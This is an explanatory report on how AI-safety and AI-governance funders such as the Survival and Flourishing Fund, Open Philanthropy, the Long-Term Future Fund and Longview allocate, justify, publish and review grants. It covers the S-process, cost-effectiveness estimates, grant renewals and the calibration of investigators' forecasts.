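The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was a recommender in late 2021, when six people allocated $9.6 million, and again on the freedom track in 2025. He announced in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he would also be an evaluator in its first round. His experience in 2021 was less orderly than one might expect from the algorithm.

Mowshowitz found that recommenders mostly applied a series of filters. They considered whether an applicant's cause mattered, whether the plan would accomplish anything, whether the team could carry it out, whether anyone knew them, and whether the project might backfire. Applicants who passed could expect funding, because there was more money than the recommenders could find good uses for. Each recommender, acting alone, would have returned a substantial part of the total.

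Policy groups with familiar plans got through the filters more easily. If a group proposed to write papers explaining that safe AI development costs more than unsafe development, recommenders tended to accept that this would do some good. They responded similarly to general promises to gain influence, although Mowshowitz was unsure that such influence led to anything. Projects that were easy to describe had an advantage over odd but potentially more valuable ones, even though the method is supposed to favour strong individual convictions.

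The way recommenders entered their values also rewarded large requests. They set the value of the first dollar, *v*, and the grant size at which more money would be useless, *M*. By default, the software drew a straight line between the two, so the next dollar after a grant of *x* was worth *v*(1 − *x*/*M*). If a recommender keeps giving until the next dollar is worth half as much as the first, a group that can use $200,000 gets $100,000, and a group that persuades the recommender it can use $400,000 gets $200,000. Recommenders could change the curve's shape to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought they didn't correct enough.

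Harm was harder to express because the recommenders could not enter negative values, so the algorithm treated "not very useful" and "actively dangerous" almost alike. In the example above, the advocacy group would have received the same $200,000 even if A had considered it dangerous. In practice, discussion partly made up for this, and several organisations lost support after other recommenders argued that they were harmful. Mowshowitz wanted the software to accept negative numbers and show them to everyone. Lightcone Commons has kept the permissive approach, and no funder or evaluator can block someone else's grant.

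Some of this account is out of date. By mid-2025 a recommender had told the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, that the main obstacle to funding it was a surplus of better US policy organisations. Passing the filters was evidently not enough to win a grant in that round.

### Trust in people and their references

All four methods depend heavily on opinions about people. In its early account, Open Philanthropy said that if a person or organisation was strong enough, its own staff didn't want to worry too much about whether the idea looked good to them. They treated the idea mostly as a sign that the grantee had a use for more money. None of Open Philanthropy's criteria required a strong track record. Longview's investigators ask how competent the "key people we're betting on" are. When the LTFF gave a repeat grant to Ought, a nonprofit testing ideas for making AI systems safe,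 *Long-Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* cited an approach worth trying and a strong team.

Ought applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021 too. Mowshowitz's first instinct was that its work did net harm, and he noticed that much of the other recommenders' enthusiasm came from knowing the people involved, whom he had never met. He eventually decided the work was probably positive and stopped opposing it. The others may well have known something important that wasn't in the application. But an equally good team that the recommenders didn't know would have had to earn that confidence in the few hours they could spare.

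For policy work, references can be the best evidence available. A congressional aide may tell a funder privately what they would not put in writing, such as that a think tank's briefing changed a bill or that the office stopped reading its emails months ago. Some funders choose evaluators with this in mind. *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the announcement of an earlier programme run by Habryka's organisation, said the programme had chosen about five evaluators for their general reasoning ability and for networks that included applicants and their references.

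Evaluators without such contacts rely on the judgment of people who have them. One Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender told the Center for AI Policy that they were not a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were. That is sensible for a non-expert, and probably better than guessing, but it means the algorithm treats the recommender's numbers as a separate opinion when they largely reflect other people's views.

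In a small field, the same person may be advising several funders. Suppose a respected former Senate staffer has a low opinion of the think tank and shares it with a Coefficient investigator, two people at Longview and a recommender. The think tank then receives three rejections that look independent but come from one person's opinion. This is efficient if the staffer is right, but if the staffer is wrong, or is remembering a dispute from five years ago, none of the four decision methods would catch the error, because they all combine opinions after people have formed them.

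### Putting a number on it

An estimate of benefit per dollar could reduce this dependence on reputation by forcing evaluators to show their reasoning. Funders have tried this, though not often. Muehlhauser (2016) wrote in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that Open Philanthropy's grant decisions "rely crucially on our uncertain, subjective judgments". Its numerical forecasts, such as a 20% chance that a criminal justice campaign would succeed, were only one part of a cost-effectiveness estimate. According to a guess in a reply in *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, LTFF managers made explicit back-of-the-envelope calculations for 5–20% of grants, and each evaluator decided whether to make one.

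One proposed unit is the *micro-doom*, a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe. A project that lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points averts 100 micro-dooms. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* considers a typical safety researcher who averts 31 over a career. If 10³⁶ people could eventually live in the galaxy, averting one micro-doom saves 10³⁰ expected lives, so the career saves roughly 10³¹. Such numbers may persuade someone to enter the field, but they don't help a funder choose between two grants, because the same factor multiplies both.

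Micro-dooms per dollar would let funders compare research, lobbying and public campaigns on one scale. An LTFF manager once suggested the measure to the Center for AI Policy for this purpose. By 2025 he had concluded that correct cost-effectiveness estimates were very difficult to make, and that funders mostly had to rely on their best qualitative guesses. He believed that most grantmakers agreed.

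The think tank's incident-reporting rule shows why he might have changed his mind. Suppose a working rule would avert 100 micro-dooms, and the $1 million grant raises the chance of getting that rule from 15% to 17%. The grant then averts an expected 2 micro-dooms, at $500,000 each. But a pessimist could reasonably say that the rule would avert only 10 and that the grant raises its chances by half a percentage point. The grant then averts 0.05 micro-dooms, at a rate of $20 million per micro-doom. An optimist who thinks the rule would avert 1,000, and that the grant raises its chances from zero to 17%, gets 170 micro-dooms at about $6,000 each.

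The highest cost is more than 3,000 times the lowest, and nothing the think tank could put in its application would rule out either. A funder could use the calculation to find out where two evaluators disagree, which may be worth an afternoon's work. I doubt the funder could use it to choose between two respectable policy groups.

The S-process is a small test of what happens when evaluators have to supply numbers. Mowshowitz thought that honest estimates of impact should have differed between organisations by factors of ten or more. In 2021, none of the six recommenders entered numbers that far apart. They ranked the applicants by preference and then chose numbers to fit the ranking.

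## What reasons do published grant write-ups give?

Outsiders rarely see the scores, forecasts and objections behind a grant. They can read the grant write-up if the funder publishes one, and it may be anywhere from one sentence to several paragraphs long. The most useful reason for an outsider would be evidence of past results, such as a report that officials drew on when they wrote a rule. Funders also give their opinion of the people involved or explain how the project fits their strategy. Many write-ups only describe the work, so readers learn what the money is for but not why the funder chose this group over another.

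### Open Philanthropy's short entries

Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million to RAND, a large American research organisation, for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. Matheny chose to spend it on a training programme in technology policy and a research fund on emerging technology and security. In its public entry for the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had been impressed with Matheny's past work at IARPA (which funds research for US intelligence agencies), at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and in the White House. It also believed that RAND was "well-positioned to use such funding to great impact".

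Open Philanthropy's explanation is mostly a judgment of Matheny. It lists three places where he had worked but nothing he had achieved at any of them, so a reader can't check the judgment without researching his career. The focus on Matheny does suit the gift, though, because he would decide how to spend the money. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology when it was new, and presumably knew much more about his work there than it published.

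Other governance entries give no reason for the grant. In April 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $443,732 over two years to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, for research led by Matt Sheehan on international AI governance and frontier AI companies. According to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* (2025), the grant came through a request for proposals and followed earlier support in March 2022. Open Philanthropy's staff probably looked at what Carnegie had produced in the about three years between the grants before funding it again, but the entry contains no assessment of that work. It places the grant in the focus area of "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", but the whole programme falls under that area, so this does little to explain why Open Philanthropy chose this project.

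The Tony Blair Institute received $636,000 over two years for papers, roundtables and policy briefings by a team under Jakob Mökander. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative received $35,000 to support research at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The largest of these grants gave the Center for Responsible Innovation $3 million over two years. Open Philanthropy described the centre's work only as "AI-related issue promotion, policy research and development, and educational programming". The entry mentions no past project, although the grant was for general support and was larger than RAND's.

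Larger grants don't always get longer explanations. Open Philanthropy's write-up of a $23.2 million grant to support the Centre for Effective Altruism is one sentence long.

Readers can sometimes learn more from a grant's label than from its description. Open Philanthropy called a $582,000 grant to FABRIC, in its programme for building up the catastrophic-risk field, an "exit grant" that would cover about a year of operations. Readers could tell that it planned to stop funding FABRIC, but not why. In its animal welfare programme, it labelled some grants "experimental" and explained that they had been vetted less. Neither label appears on the governance entries above, so an outsider might reasonably assume that those grants received the usual scrutiny, but can't tell what the results were.

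The RAND and Carnegie entries don't establish that Open Philanthropy's write-ups became shorter over time, because the two grants were of different kinds. RAND's money was a gift to be spent by a named leader, which called for some explanation of why he deserved the trust, while Carnegie had answered an open call with published criteria. A proper test would compare similar grants from several years. All of these entries also use the name Open Philanthropy, so they are not evidence of how much the organisation has published since it became Coefficient Giving.

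### The Long-Term Future Fund's reasons and doubts

The LTFF's managers announced that they were shortening their grant write-ups. In the first round of 2019, the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote it up, at whatever length they had time for. Some write-ups ran to many paragraphs and included the manager's main hesitations, while others were two sentences long.

One short write-up covered a grant to help Shahar Avin hire a research assistant. Avin wanted to expand the use of role-playing exercises in research and training on AI strategy. The managers wrote that they thought well of Avin's past work, linking to a report as an example, and that several people they trusted had recommended the grant. This is more explanation than Open Philanthropy gave for its grant to Carnegie. A reader can look up the report and judge it, but the recommendations are harder to use because the managers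 didn't name the recommenders or repeat what they had said.

In the same round, the LTFF paid for a two-day workshop for Europeans interested in AI governance careers. The managers agreed with the organisers that the field was immature and hard to enter, and thought the workshop would help people enter it. Another grant supported independent research on AI forecasting and strategy. The manager who recommended it had read only a little of the applicant's research and said this was not the reason for the grant, but would want to read much more if the applicant applied again in six months. This admission is more useful to an outsider than more praise would be, because it shows how little the past work influenced the decision.

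By the end of 2021 the fund was making more grants and its managers were short of time. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues wrote in *December 2021* that the write-ups were shorter than usual. They said they would probably give most future grants a one-sentence summary and write more about large or particularly interesting ones. The write-ups still varied a lot, and some governance grants from that round got more explanation than Avin's had.

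Noemi Dreksler, for example, received about $99,600 for two years of surveys on AI governance and forecasting for GovAI. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, was interested in some of the planned surveys, especially one of economists, and liked the idea of a specialist who would become unusually efficient at surveys and could cheaply supply data that others needed for decisions. This strategic argument is clear enough for a reader to dispute on its merits, but it doesn't assess how good Dreksler's earlier surveys were.

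That round also included a much smaller grant of $8,000 to an anonymous doctoral student in AI governance. Adam Gleave, the manager who assessed it, had heard good things about the student's work from experts in the field. He thought that was enough to justify a relatively small sum that would keep money problems from getting in the way of the PhD.

A later payout report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, covers 141 grants that the LTFF paid out between May 2023 and March 2024, with full write-ups for seven of them. Linchuan Zhang wrote all seven, so the author was often not the manager who had argued for the grant. The primary investigator of each grant reviewed the write-up. Because Zhang chose grants that seemed interesting and covered a wide range of the fund's work, the write-ups are good examples of how the managers reasoned but a poor guide to the average grant.

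Gabriel Mukobi received one of the seven grants, $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford with a focus on technical research for AI governance. The managers cited top grades, experience in difficult research internships and leadership of a student AI safety group. They also compared Mukobi with graduates of the MATS training programme who were near the fund's cut-off, and judged Mukobi better than the median MATS graduate at setting a direction and staying motivated. Some managers were sceptical of the proposed research, but they didn't consider this critical for a grant meant to build skills.

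The write-up also describes the grant's outcome. Mukobi reported several publications and offers from four of six PhD programmes, and finished early enough that the fund would save some of the money. Although this information came from the grantee, readers can compare it with what the managers had hoped for. The write-up provides far more detail than any of the Open Philanthropy entries, even though the grant was less than a tenth the size of Carnegie's.

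Zhang and colleagues also disclosed disagreement. The primary investigator for a $99,330 grant for websites and other shared infrastructure in AI safety was strongly in favour, but two other managers who had looked at it closely doubted that it met the funding bar. It passed after a vote. Few other public write-ups show whether staff disagreed about a grant.

### Longview's public fund

Longview Philanthropy explained its grants to the public mainly through its Emerging Challenges Fund, which took donations of any size. In addition to applying Longview's usual criteria, the fund preferred projects if a wide range of donors could understand how they would have an impact and if the grantee would benefit from having many donors instead of one or two. Both conditions favour work that is easy to discuss in public, so these grants are probably easier to explain than most of what Longview supports.

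Over half of the fund's 2024 money, $733,000, went to six civil society organisations invited to help draft the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how AI companies can comply with the EU AI Act. Longview Philanthropy argued that giving expert advice to the people shaping the law's implementation was "both vitally important and legible". It added that the groups needed a variety of funders to remain credibly independent, and that the fund could pay them quickly. These reasons all concern how well the groups and the fund suited the opportunity. The invitation suggests that somebody involved in the process valued the groups' expertise, but in its summary Longview cites nothing they had already changed.

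The fund also gave $150,000 each to the Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In its announcement, Longview summarised Horizon's grant as "placing technical expertise in government" and the Centre's as "advising on biosecurity & AI policy". It gave no reasons for either grant there, but referred readers to the full annual report for each project's theory of change, the host organisation's track record and outcomes from earlier grants.

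Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, explained its own $100,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in a couple of sentences. It noted that the Centre had worked directly with senior officials for several years and was now building up its communications. It thought the field had developed real capacity but lacked the political support to protect it. This explains why the Centre might need money now, but access to officials falls short of showing that they acted on its advice. Longview may have had quite different reasons for its grant.

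In its announcement for 2025, Longview Philanthropy reported that the fund had made six grants from $1.5 million in donations. It described the grants by type, including work on US and European AI governance, and left the individual grants for the annual report. It also reworded one test to require that grantees' case for their impact be public as well as transparent.

Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, which promotes effective charitable giving, compared some of the fund's public reasons with its private ones in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (2023). He found that Longview's staff had considered possible downsides in almost every case where he could see their internal reasoning, but the fund's public reports left those downsides out. Longview's documents for donors also tended to include fewer considerations than its staff had discussed among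 themselves.

Townsend mostly blamed his own employer, Giving What We Can, which had helped create the fund and wrote its early reports, including *Longtermism Fund* (2023). Longview chose the grants and took over the reporting in late 2023, so the finding may not apply to the 2024 and 2025 reports. Townsend also thought the LTFF published less information overall than the fund but presented it more even-handedly.

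### What funders withhold

The LTFF let grantees opt out of public reports. Bergal and colleagues explained that it also showed grantees the payout reports before publication and tried to be as transparent as it could while respecting their preferences. In the second half of 2021, 2 of 34 grantees asked to be left out. From May 2023 to March 2024, 13 grantees did so, and another 25 asked to be anonymous.

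The anonymous grantees received $790,251 and the unreported ones $529,819, together about a quarter of what the fund paid out in those 11 months. The unreported grantees received about $41,000 each, slightly more than the fund's average grant of $38,000, so the omissions weren't limited to small grants.

Some grantees have good reasons for secrecy, such as a personal need for privacy or research into a danger whose details could help someone cause it. One of Zhang's seven write-ups concerns an anonymous researcher who received $17,000 to look for security weaknesses in new biotechnology. Zhang withheld the name and some details but still described the experts' opinions and the project's risks, which shows that a funder can publish much of its reasoning while protecting a grantee.

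Zhang had become slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants. Some grantees may ask for anonymity just because having a public funding source is annoying. Zhang thought this was understandable for each person but left the wider community less informed. At least one other manager disagreed.

Governance grantees also have political reasons to keep their grants private. When a reader noted that one list of LTFF grants was almost all technical, the fund replied that it was trying to support more policy work, but that its association with effective altruism made such grants difficult to publicise. A group that briefs lawmakers from both parties may well worry that an opponent will use a funder's name against it. If policy groups ask for secrecy more often than technical researchers do, counting published grants will underestimate how much governance work the fund supported.

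A reader of *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* counted 52 grantees that had kept their grants private, and asked whether accountability could justify requiring publication when there was no safety reason for secrecy. Another commenter sympathised with people who didn't want a public link to effective altruism in exchange for a fairly small grant. A funder could reasonably insist on publishing a $3 million grant to a lobbying group, because the public has an interest in knowing who is paying, but the argument is much weaker for an $8,000 grant to a student.

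Letting grantees read a draft can catch factual errors, but it also gives the writer a reason to soften criticism of someone the funder may work with again. Sharing a draft more widely sometimes adds criticism instead. After a senior researcher read a private draft and objected strongly to Zhang's praise for one technical project, Zhang published the objection alongside the praise.

Longview withholds the most. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* warns donors that many of Longview's grant recommendations are not public. Longview's report on the Frontier AI Fund is available to potential donors of more than $100,000, but Longview names none of the fund's first 18 grantees on its web page. Longview explained that sending reports only to donors lets its private funds support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". High-variance projects could turn out very well or very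 badly, so a second opinion about possible harm might be most useful for these grants, but outsiders see the least about them.

Even Townsend, who had Longview's cooperation, received some documents with sensitive points anonymised. In one of them, Longview had redacted the calculation of the grant's size.

The public share of Longview's work was always small. The $1.5 million that donors gave to the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2025 was under 3% of the money Longview directed that year, and the fund is now closing. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that running a public fund well takes sustained attention and that Longview is better placed to advise major donors. The fund's managers planned a final grant report for later in 2026. After that, outsiders will have much less information about Longview's grants unless it starts publishing its private funds' reports.

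### What an outsider can infer

The thirteen governance grants above fall into these groups by the kind of reason given, counting the six European groups as one grant. Avin's grant appears twice because the LTFF gave two kinds of reason for it.

| Stated reason | Grants |
|---|---|
| Past results | Avin (an earlier report) |
| Judgment of people | RAND, Avin, the anonymous PhD student, Mukobi |
| Fit with strategy | The careers workshop, Dreksler, the six European groups |
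| Description only | Carnegie, Tony Blair Institute, Center for Responsible Innovation, Oxford Martin; Horizon and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (in Longview's announcement) |

This isn't a random sample, so the proportions don't mean much. Still, none of the stated reasons mentions a law, rule or official decision that the grantee had influenced. That is unsurprising for students and new projects. For established policy organisations, the funder may have had no such evidence, or it may have had a private remark from an official that it couldn't publish. The write-ups are compatible with both explanations, which have very different implications for how well funders evaluate their grantees.

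A reader also can't tell from a short write-up how strongly the funder believed in a grant. At the LTFF's 2023 threshold of 2.9, projects that scored 2.91 and 4.5 would both have been funded, and their one-sentence summaries could be equally bland. A write-up that mentions no objections is also weak evidence that nobody objected, given what Townsend found in Longview's files.

The lack of write-ups for rejected applications is a larger gap. Between May 2023 and March 2024, the LTFF approved 159 of the 672 applications it considered in detail, and rejected another 153 at first glance. Outsiders can read why the managers admired Mukobi, but not about the 513 applicants rejected after detailed consideration. If most of them also had excellent grades and strong references, those qualities can't have decided who got funded. Inferring one funder's opinion from another's is risky too. Bergal, who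 also worked at Open Philanthropy, warned that neither a grant from the LTFF nor a reservation in its reports indicated how an applicant would fare there.

The entries are more useful as a record of who received money, how much, when and for what. They can also show repeat funding. Open Philanthropy's second grant to Carnegie suggests that Open Philanthropy's staff saw nothing in the first three years bad enough to rule out another, which is some evidence of competent work, though not of influence on policy. Even a brief description can give outsiders something to look up, such as whether the Tony Blair Institute published its papers and held its roundtables. To find out whether a minister acted differently afterwards, they would have to ask people who were present.

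## How do funders review a grant and decide whether to renew it?

Funders usually learn more about a grantee after making a grant than they publish. Staff talk to the grantee during the work, and if it wants more money, an investigator has to consider what the first grant achieved. Open Philanthropy's staff originally expected to do much more, by reviewing each grant's performance in depth and publishing the results.

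### Why Open Philanthropy gave up in-depth reviews

Open Philanthropy abandoned that plan in March 2018. As Davis explained in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (2018), the first grants were coming to an end, and following each one closely had taught staff little. Open Philanthropy had assumed that it might benefit from asking for detailed reports, as many philanthropists do to confirm that a grantee spent the money exactly as intended. But it was deliberately funding long shots, which often fail even when the grantee does everything it promised.

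Staff switched to informal phone calls, about every six months, on what was working, what was difficult and what the grantee planned next. They recorded three kinds of information:

- An *update* is a development that raises or lowers the grant's expected impact, compared with what staff expected when they made it. Since success was uncertain at the start, meeting an objective usually counts as a positive update.
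- A *lesson* is a change in the investigator's view of how to give well, either in one field or in general.
- *Impact* is a major milestone that staff are reasonably confident made the world better or worse. Where they can, they put a number on it, such as a change in the chance of a global catastrophe over the next 50 years.

For the think tank with the incident-reporting rule, a published draft would count as an update, and so would its main ally in Congress losing an election. Staff might record impact if the rule took effect and they were fairly confident it would do good. If companies responded to the rule by investigating fewer incidents, the grant investigator might draw a lesson about reporting rules in general.

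A project that an investigator gave a 50% chance of success can fail without producing a lesson. Davis's example of a failure that did produce one was a programme that aimed to help 150 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States but helped 58. American farmers were less interested than Open Philanthropy had expected, and the visa process was more cumbersome. Open Philanthropy didn't renew the grant, but two of the farms later secured visas for 59 Haitian workers on their own, which a review on the day the grant ended would have missed.

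Clear results like these were the exception. Davis wrote that groups working on policy, advocacy or field-building rarely succeeded or failed clearly during a single grant. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Niskanen Center and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, two Washington think tanks, without any major updates. In such cases, staff mostly decide whether a group that did roughly what it said it would is still worth funding.

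Davis's argument is a weaker reason to stop studying grants closely, because a funder can judge its whole portfolio only if somebody collects the results. Open Philanthropy still planned to publish what it learned from especially informative cases, such as those with unusually clear lessons or impact. Readers therefore have fewer dull reports to read, but the published cases will be more dramatic than the typical grant.

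### The evidence behind one policy renewal

One of the cases Davis cited shows what Open Philanthropy accepted as evidence of policy influence. In April 2015 it gave $300,000, half of the first-phase budget, to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, which advocates better US defences against biological threats. The panel published 33 recommendations that October. In 2016 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $1.3 million, later raised to $1.8 million, and gave three reasons to think that the panel had already affected policy:

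- The House's version of the annual defence bill and separate Senate legislation both contained language that matched two of the panel's three overarching recommendations, for a biodefence council at the White House and a national biodefence strategy.
- John Brennan, the director of the CIA, cited the panel's work in a speech at the Council on Foreign Relations.
- Several references to the panel in congressional hearings suggested that it was winning supporters there.

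The bills are the strongest evidence, since anyone can compare them with the report. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that Congress might have considered similar legislation anyway, but thought it reasonable to credit the panel because the bills reflected its specific recommendations. This reasoning is more convincing if the recommendations were unusual, but Open Philanthropy called them "practical and largely uncontroversial", which makes it more likely that somebody else would have proposed them.

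Suppose such bills had a 30% chance of appearing without the panel and a 60% chance with it. Once they have appeared, there is a 50% chance that they would not have done so without the panel, because (60 − 30) ÷ 60 = 0.5. If the chance without the panel was 50%, the result falls to about 17%. Both figures assume that the panel never discouraged anyone from drafting such a bill. The bills would look the same whether or not they depended on the panel, so an investigator would have to ask the people who drafted them.

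The investigator, Jaime Yassif, read the panel's report, had three phone calls with its staff and assessed its influence from materials they supplied. The staff presumably did not look for evidence that the panel's work had been ignored. For the next review, Open Philanthropy planned to consider what congressional aides and officials thought of the work and whether the panel got meetings with the new administration. It also planned to consider whether the government adopted any of the panel's priority recommendations and was better prepared as a result.

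These were good questions, but Open Philanthropy didn't answer them on its later grant pages. It recommended another $2.59 million for the panel in 2018 and $2.97 million in 2020, by which time the panel had become the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. Both pages describe the group's activities but report no results. The public explanation had shrunk to a paragraph, even though the grants had grown about tenfold since 2015.

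Entries for AI governance renewals can include just as little detail. Open Philanthropy made a separate gift of $6 million to RAND, which Matheny allocated to its Technology and Security Policy Center. The entry lists earlier support from July 2024, but not what it achieved.

### Check-ins and renewals now

Coefficient Giving doesn't require formal written reports by default, but the law sometimes does, typically for grants to individuals, companies and foreign organisations without US tax-exempt status, and for grants that involve lobbying. An AI governance group that lobbies may therefore have to file a report that a research-only think tank wouldn't. These reports are brief, and Coefficient or its funding partners collect them to meet a legal requirement, so they may contain little about impact.

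For most grants, the investigator checks in with the grantee by call or form, commonly every six months, about progress, difficulties and any questions left open when Coefficient approved the grant. Some small grants have no check-ins, while other grants have more frequent ones or formal reports. A two-year grant on the usual schedule would have about three check-ins before the renewal decision.

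The renewal investigation resembles the original one but can be faster and simpler. It concentrates on progress since the last grant and the case for another round. As Davis described the main steps in 2018, investigators tried to answer the questions they had raised in the original investigation, scored their own predictions, and considered whether the strategy needed to change.

An informal call takes less of the grantee's time than a written report, and people will often mention a problem on the phone that they would leave out of a document. But the grantee knows that the caller will help decide on its next grant, and the caller is often the person who argued for the last one, so both would like to conclude that the last grant went well.

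Longview Philanthropy has its staff investigate five questions at each check-in:

1. Has the grant made the world better, and how?
2. How has it performed relative to expectations?
3. Has it changed their views on this area or type of work?
4. Would they make the grant again?
5. Should they consider renewing it in the next funding cycle?

The first three questions correspond closely to Open Philanthropy's impact, updates and lessons. The fourth is harder to interpret because, when a good bet fails, staff could answer "yes" because the reasoning was sound or "no" because the money achieved nothing. When a grant comes up for renewal, Longview investigates again whether it is confident that the project should continue. This guards against renewing out of habit, but less so if the same person does both investigations, and Longview doesn't say whether they do.

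In December 2020, Adam Gleave, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, said the fund was happy to renew a grant if the applicant had made "strong progress" and working independently was still the best option for them. He gave the examples of Robert Miles and Joe Collman, whom the fund had first supported in 2019. He expected most grants to individuals not to be renewed, because most paid for a career change or a one-off project.

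The bar tended to be higher for renewals than for first grants. This makes sense for a fund that takes risks on unproven people. If one in five new grantees turns out to be excellent, the first grants may be worth making mainly to find that one. By the time the other four reapply, the fund no longer has that reason to support them.

The Long-Term Future Fund had more trouble evaluating organisations. Oliver Habryka doubted that the fund had the staff to assess a group whose budget had grown to $1 million a year, or even to justify giving such a group $500,000. He preferred to fund projects early and let other funders take over once they were established. A colleague was more optimistic and suggested a separate team for larger grants. In early 2025 the fund tried returning to fixed application rounds, partly to give donors clearer feedback on the impact of their contributions.

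### The OpenAI grant

The best-known gap in Open Philanthropy's public reviews concerns a grant made before the 2018 change. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The grant was much larger than Open Philanthropy's others on AI risk. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the work the money funded.

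Open Philanthropy also published the questions it would use to judge the grant. Staff would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to their own thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the few leading AI research groups, and how closely its leaders agreed with Open Philanthropy about the risks. They planned an informal review each year and a deeper one at the end of the three years. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force" for reducing risks from AI, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

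Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published the in-depth review of its three-year OpenAI grant. The grant page still had none in April 2024, four years after the term ended. In a 2020 account for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser praised some of OpenAI's reports on where AI might be heading but didn't assess the grant. Nobody who replied to Magnuson's *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?* (2022) could point to a published review. Staff may still have reviewed the grant internally.

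Magnuson also found no later grants to OpenAI in the public database, and took this to mean that Open Philanthropy had not found it to be a positive force. That is possible, but Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied with a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI adopted a limited-profit structure in 2019 and so had much better sources of money. Open Philanthropy could have considered the partnership a great success and still seen no reason to fund more of it.

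Karnofsky informally defended the grant to OpenAI on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He accepted the main complaint against OpenAI, that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but disputed that the grant had done more harm than good. He argued that OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. The first question Open Philanthropy had said it would ask was whether his involvement had changed any of OpenAI's decisions. He said that taking part in its early decisions had brought benefits, but he named no decision that had gone differently because he was there.

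A public review would have been difficult to write because board discussions are usually confidential and one member's influence is hard to establish. Karnofsky was also Open Philanthropy's executive director, so his own staff would have been assessing his performance. Open Philanthropy disclosed on the grant page that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario was a researcher at OpenAI, an adviser to Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky's housemate. An outside reviewer could have dealt with some of these problems.

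The new 2018 policy may have superseded the plan. But Open Philanthropy still intended to publish especially informative cases, and a $30 million grant that came with a board seat at a leading AI developer would surely have been one.

### How investigators score their predictions

Written forecasts make a later review easier because they fix what the investigator expected before anyone knows the result. Open Philanthropy's internal write-ups had an optional table for this purpose. For the think tank, an investigator might have filled it in as follows, adding the last column later:

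| Confidence | Prediction | Deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | The think tank will publish a full draft of the rule | End of year one | True |
| 60% | A federal agency will ask for a briefing on it | End of year two | False |

After the organisation approved a grant, staff copied the predictions into a database, as Prieto described in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022). If the grant came up for renewal, the investigator usually scored the predictions while gathering information on how the grant had gone. Otherwise, the investigator was supposed to score them after their deadlines. The software then showed investigators how often their predictions came true at each level of confidence.

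Grant write-ups typically had three to eight predictions. One investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by 2018. Another gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would rate a grantee's work "very good" after two years. A third was 80% confident that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. Investigators help decide on renewals, so one who predicts a renewal and then successfully argues for it will be correct regardless of what the grant achieved.

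Prieto measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between each forecast and the result. If *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, each forecast scores (*p* − *y*)². The think tank's first prediction scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and the second scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, so the average is 0.20. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

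### What the scores showed in 2022

By 16 March 2022, Open Philanthropy staff had made 2,850 predictions across all its causes. Of the 1,345 that were due, investigators had marked 382 as true and 361 as false. The average Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.250 from predicting 50% every time.

In slides for a forecasting workshop, Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, split the score into three parts:

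Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + entropy = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

*Miscalibration* measures the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. It was very small, at 0.004, so events that investigators called 60% likely happened roughly 60% of the time. *Entropy* depends only on the share of all predictions that came true. That share was 51%, so entropy was 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.250, the highest value possible.

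*Resolution* measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. The best possible value here was 0.25, and Open Philanthropy's investigators scored 0.037. They would have scored about the same by sorting the predictions into two equal groups, with 71% coming true in one and 32% in the other. Their forecasts were therefore informative, but not very. Someone who gave every prediction a 51% chance would have been almost perfectly calibrated but had no resolution, and such forecasts wouldn't help a funder choose between grantees.

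Investigators usually made these forecasts in seconds or minutes. Muehlhauser suspected that people can become well calibrated just by reflecting on how much they know, but that better resolution requires research on each question. Prieto wasn't sure the extra time would be worthwhile. In notes to a version of the study posted on the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy compared its score with 0.21 for untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, and 0.150 for the forecasting site Metaculus. The comparison is rough because those forecasters answered different questions and could revise their answers.

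The most striking error was in the eight predictions made with more than 90% confidence, only slightly more than half of which came true. If five came true, the method Prieto used for the uncertainty ranges gives a plausible range of about 35% to 83% for how often such predictions come true. Investigators were probably too confident, but the sample is far too small to tell by how much.

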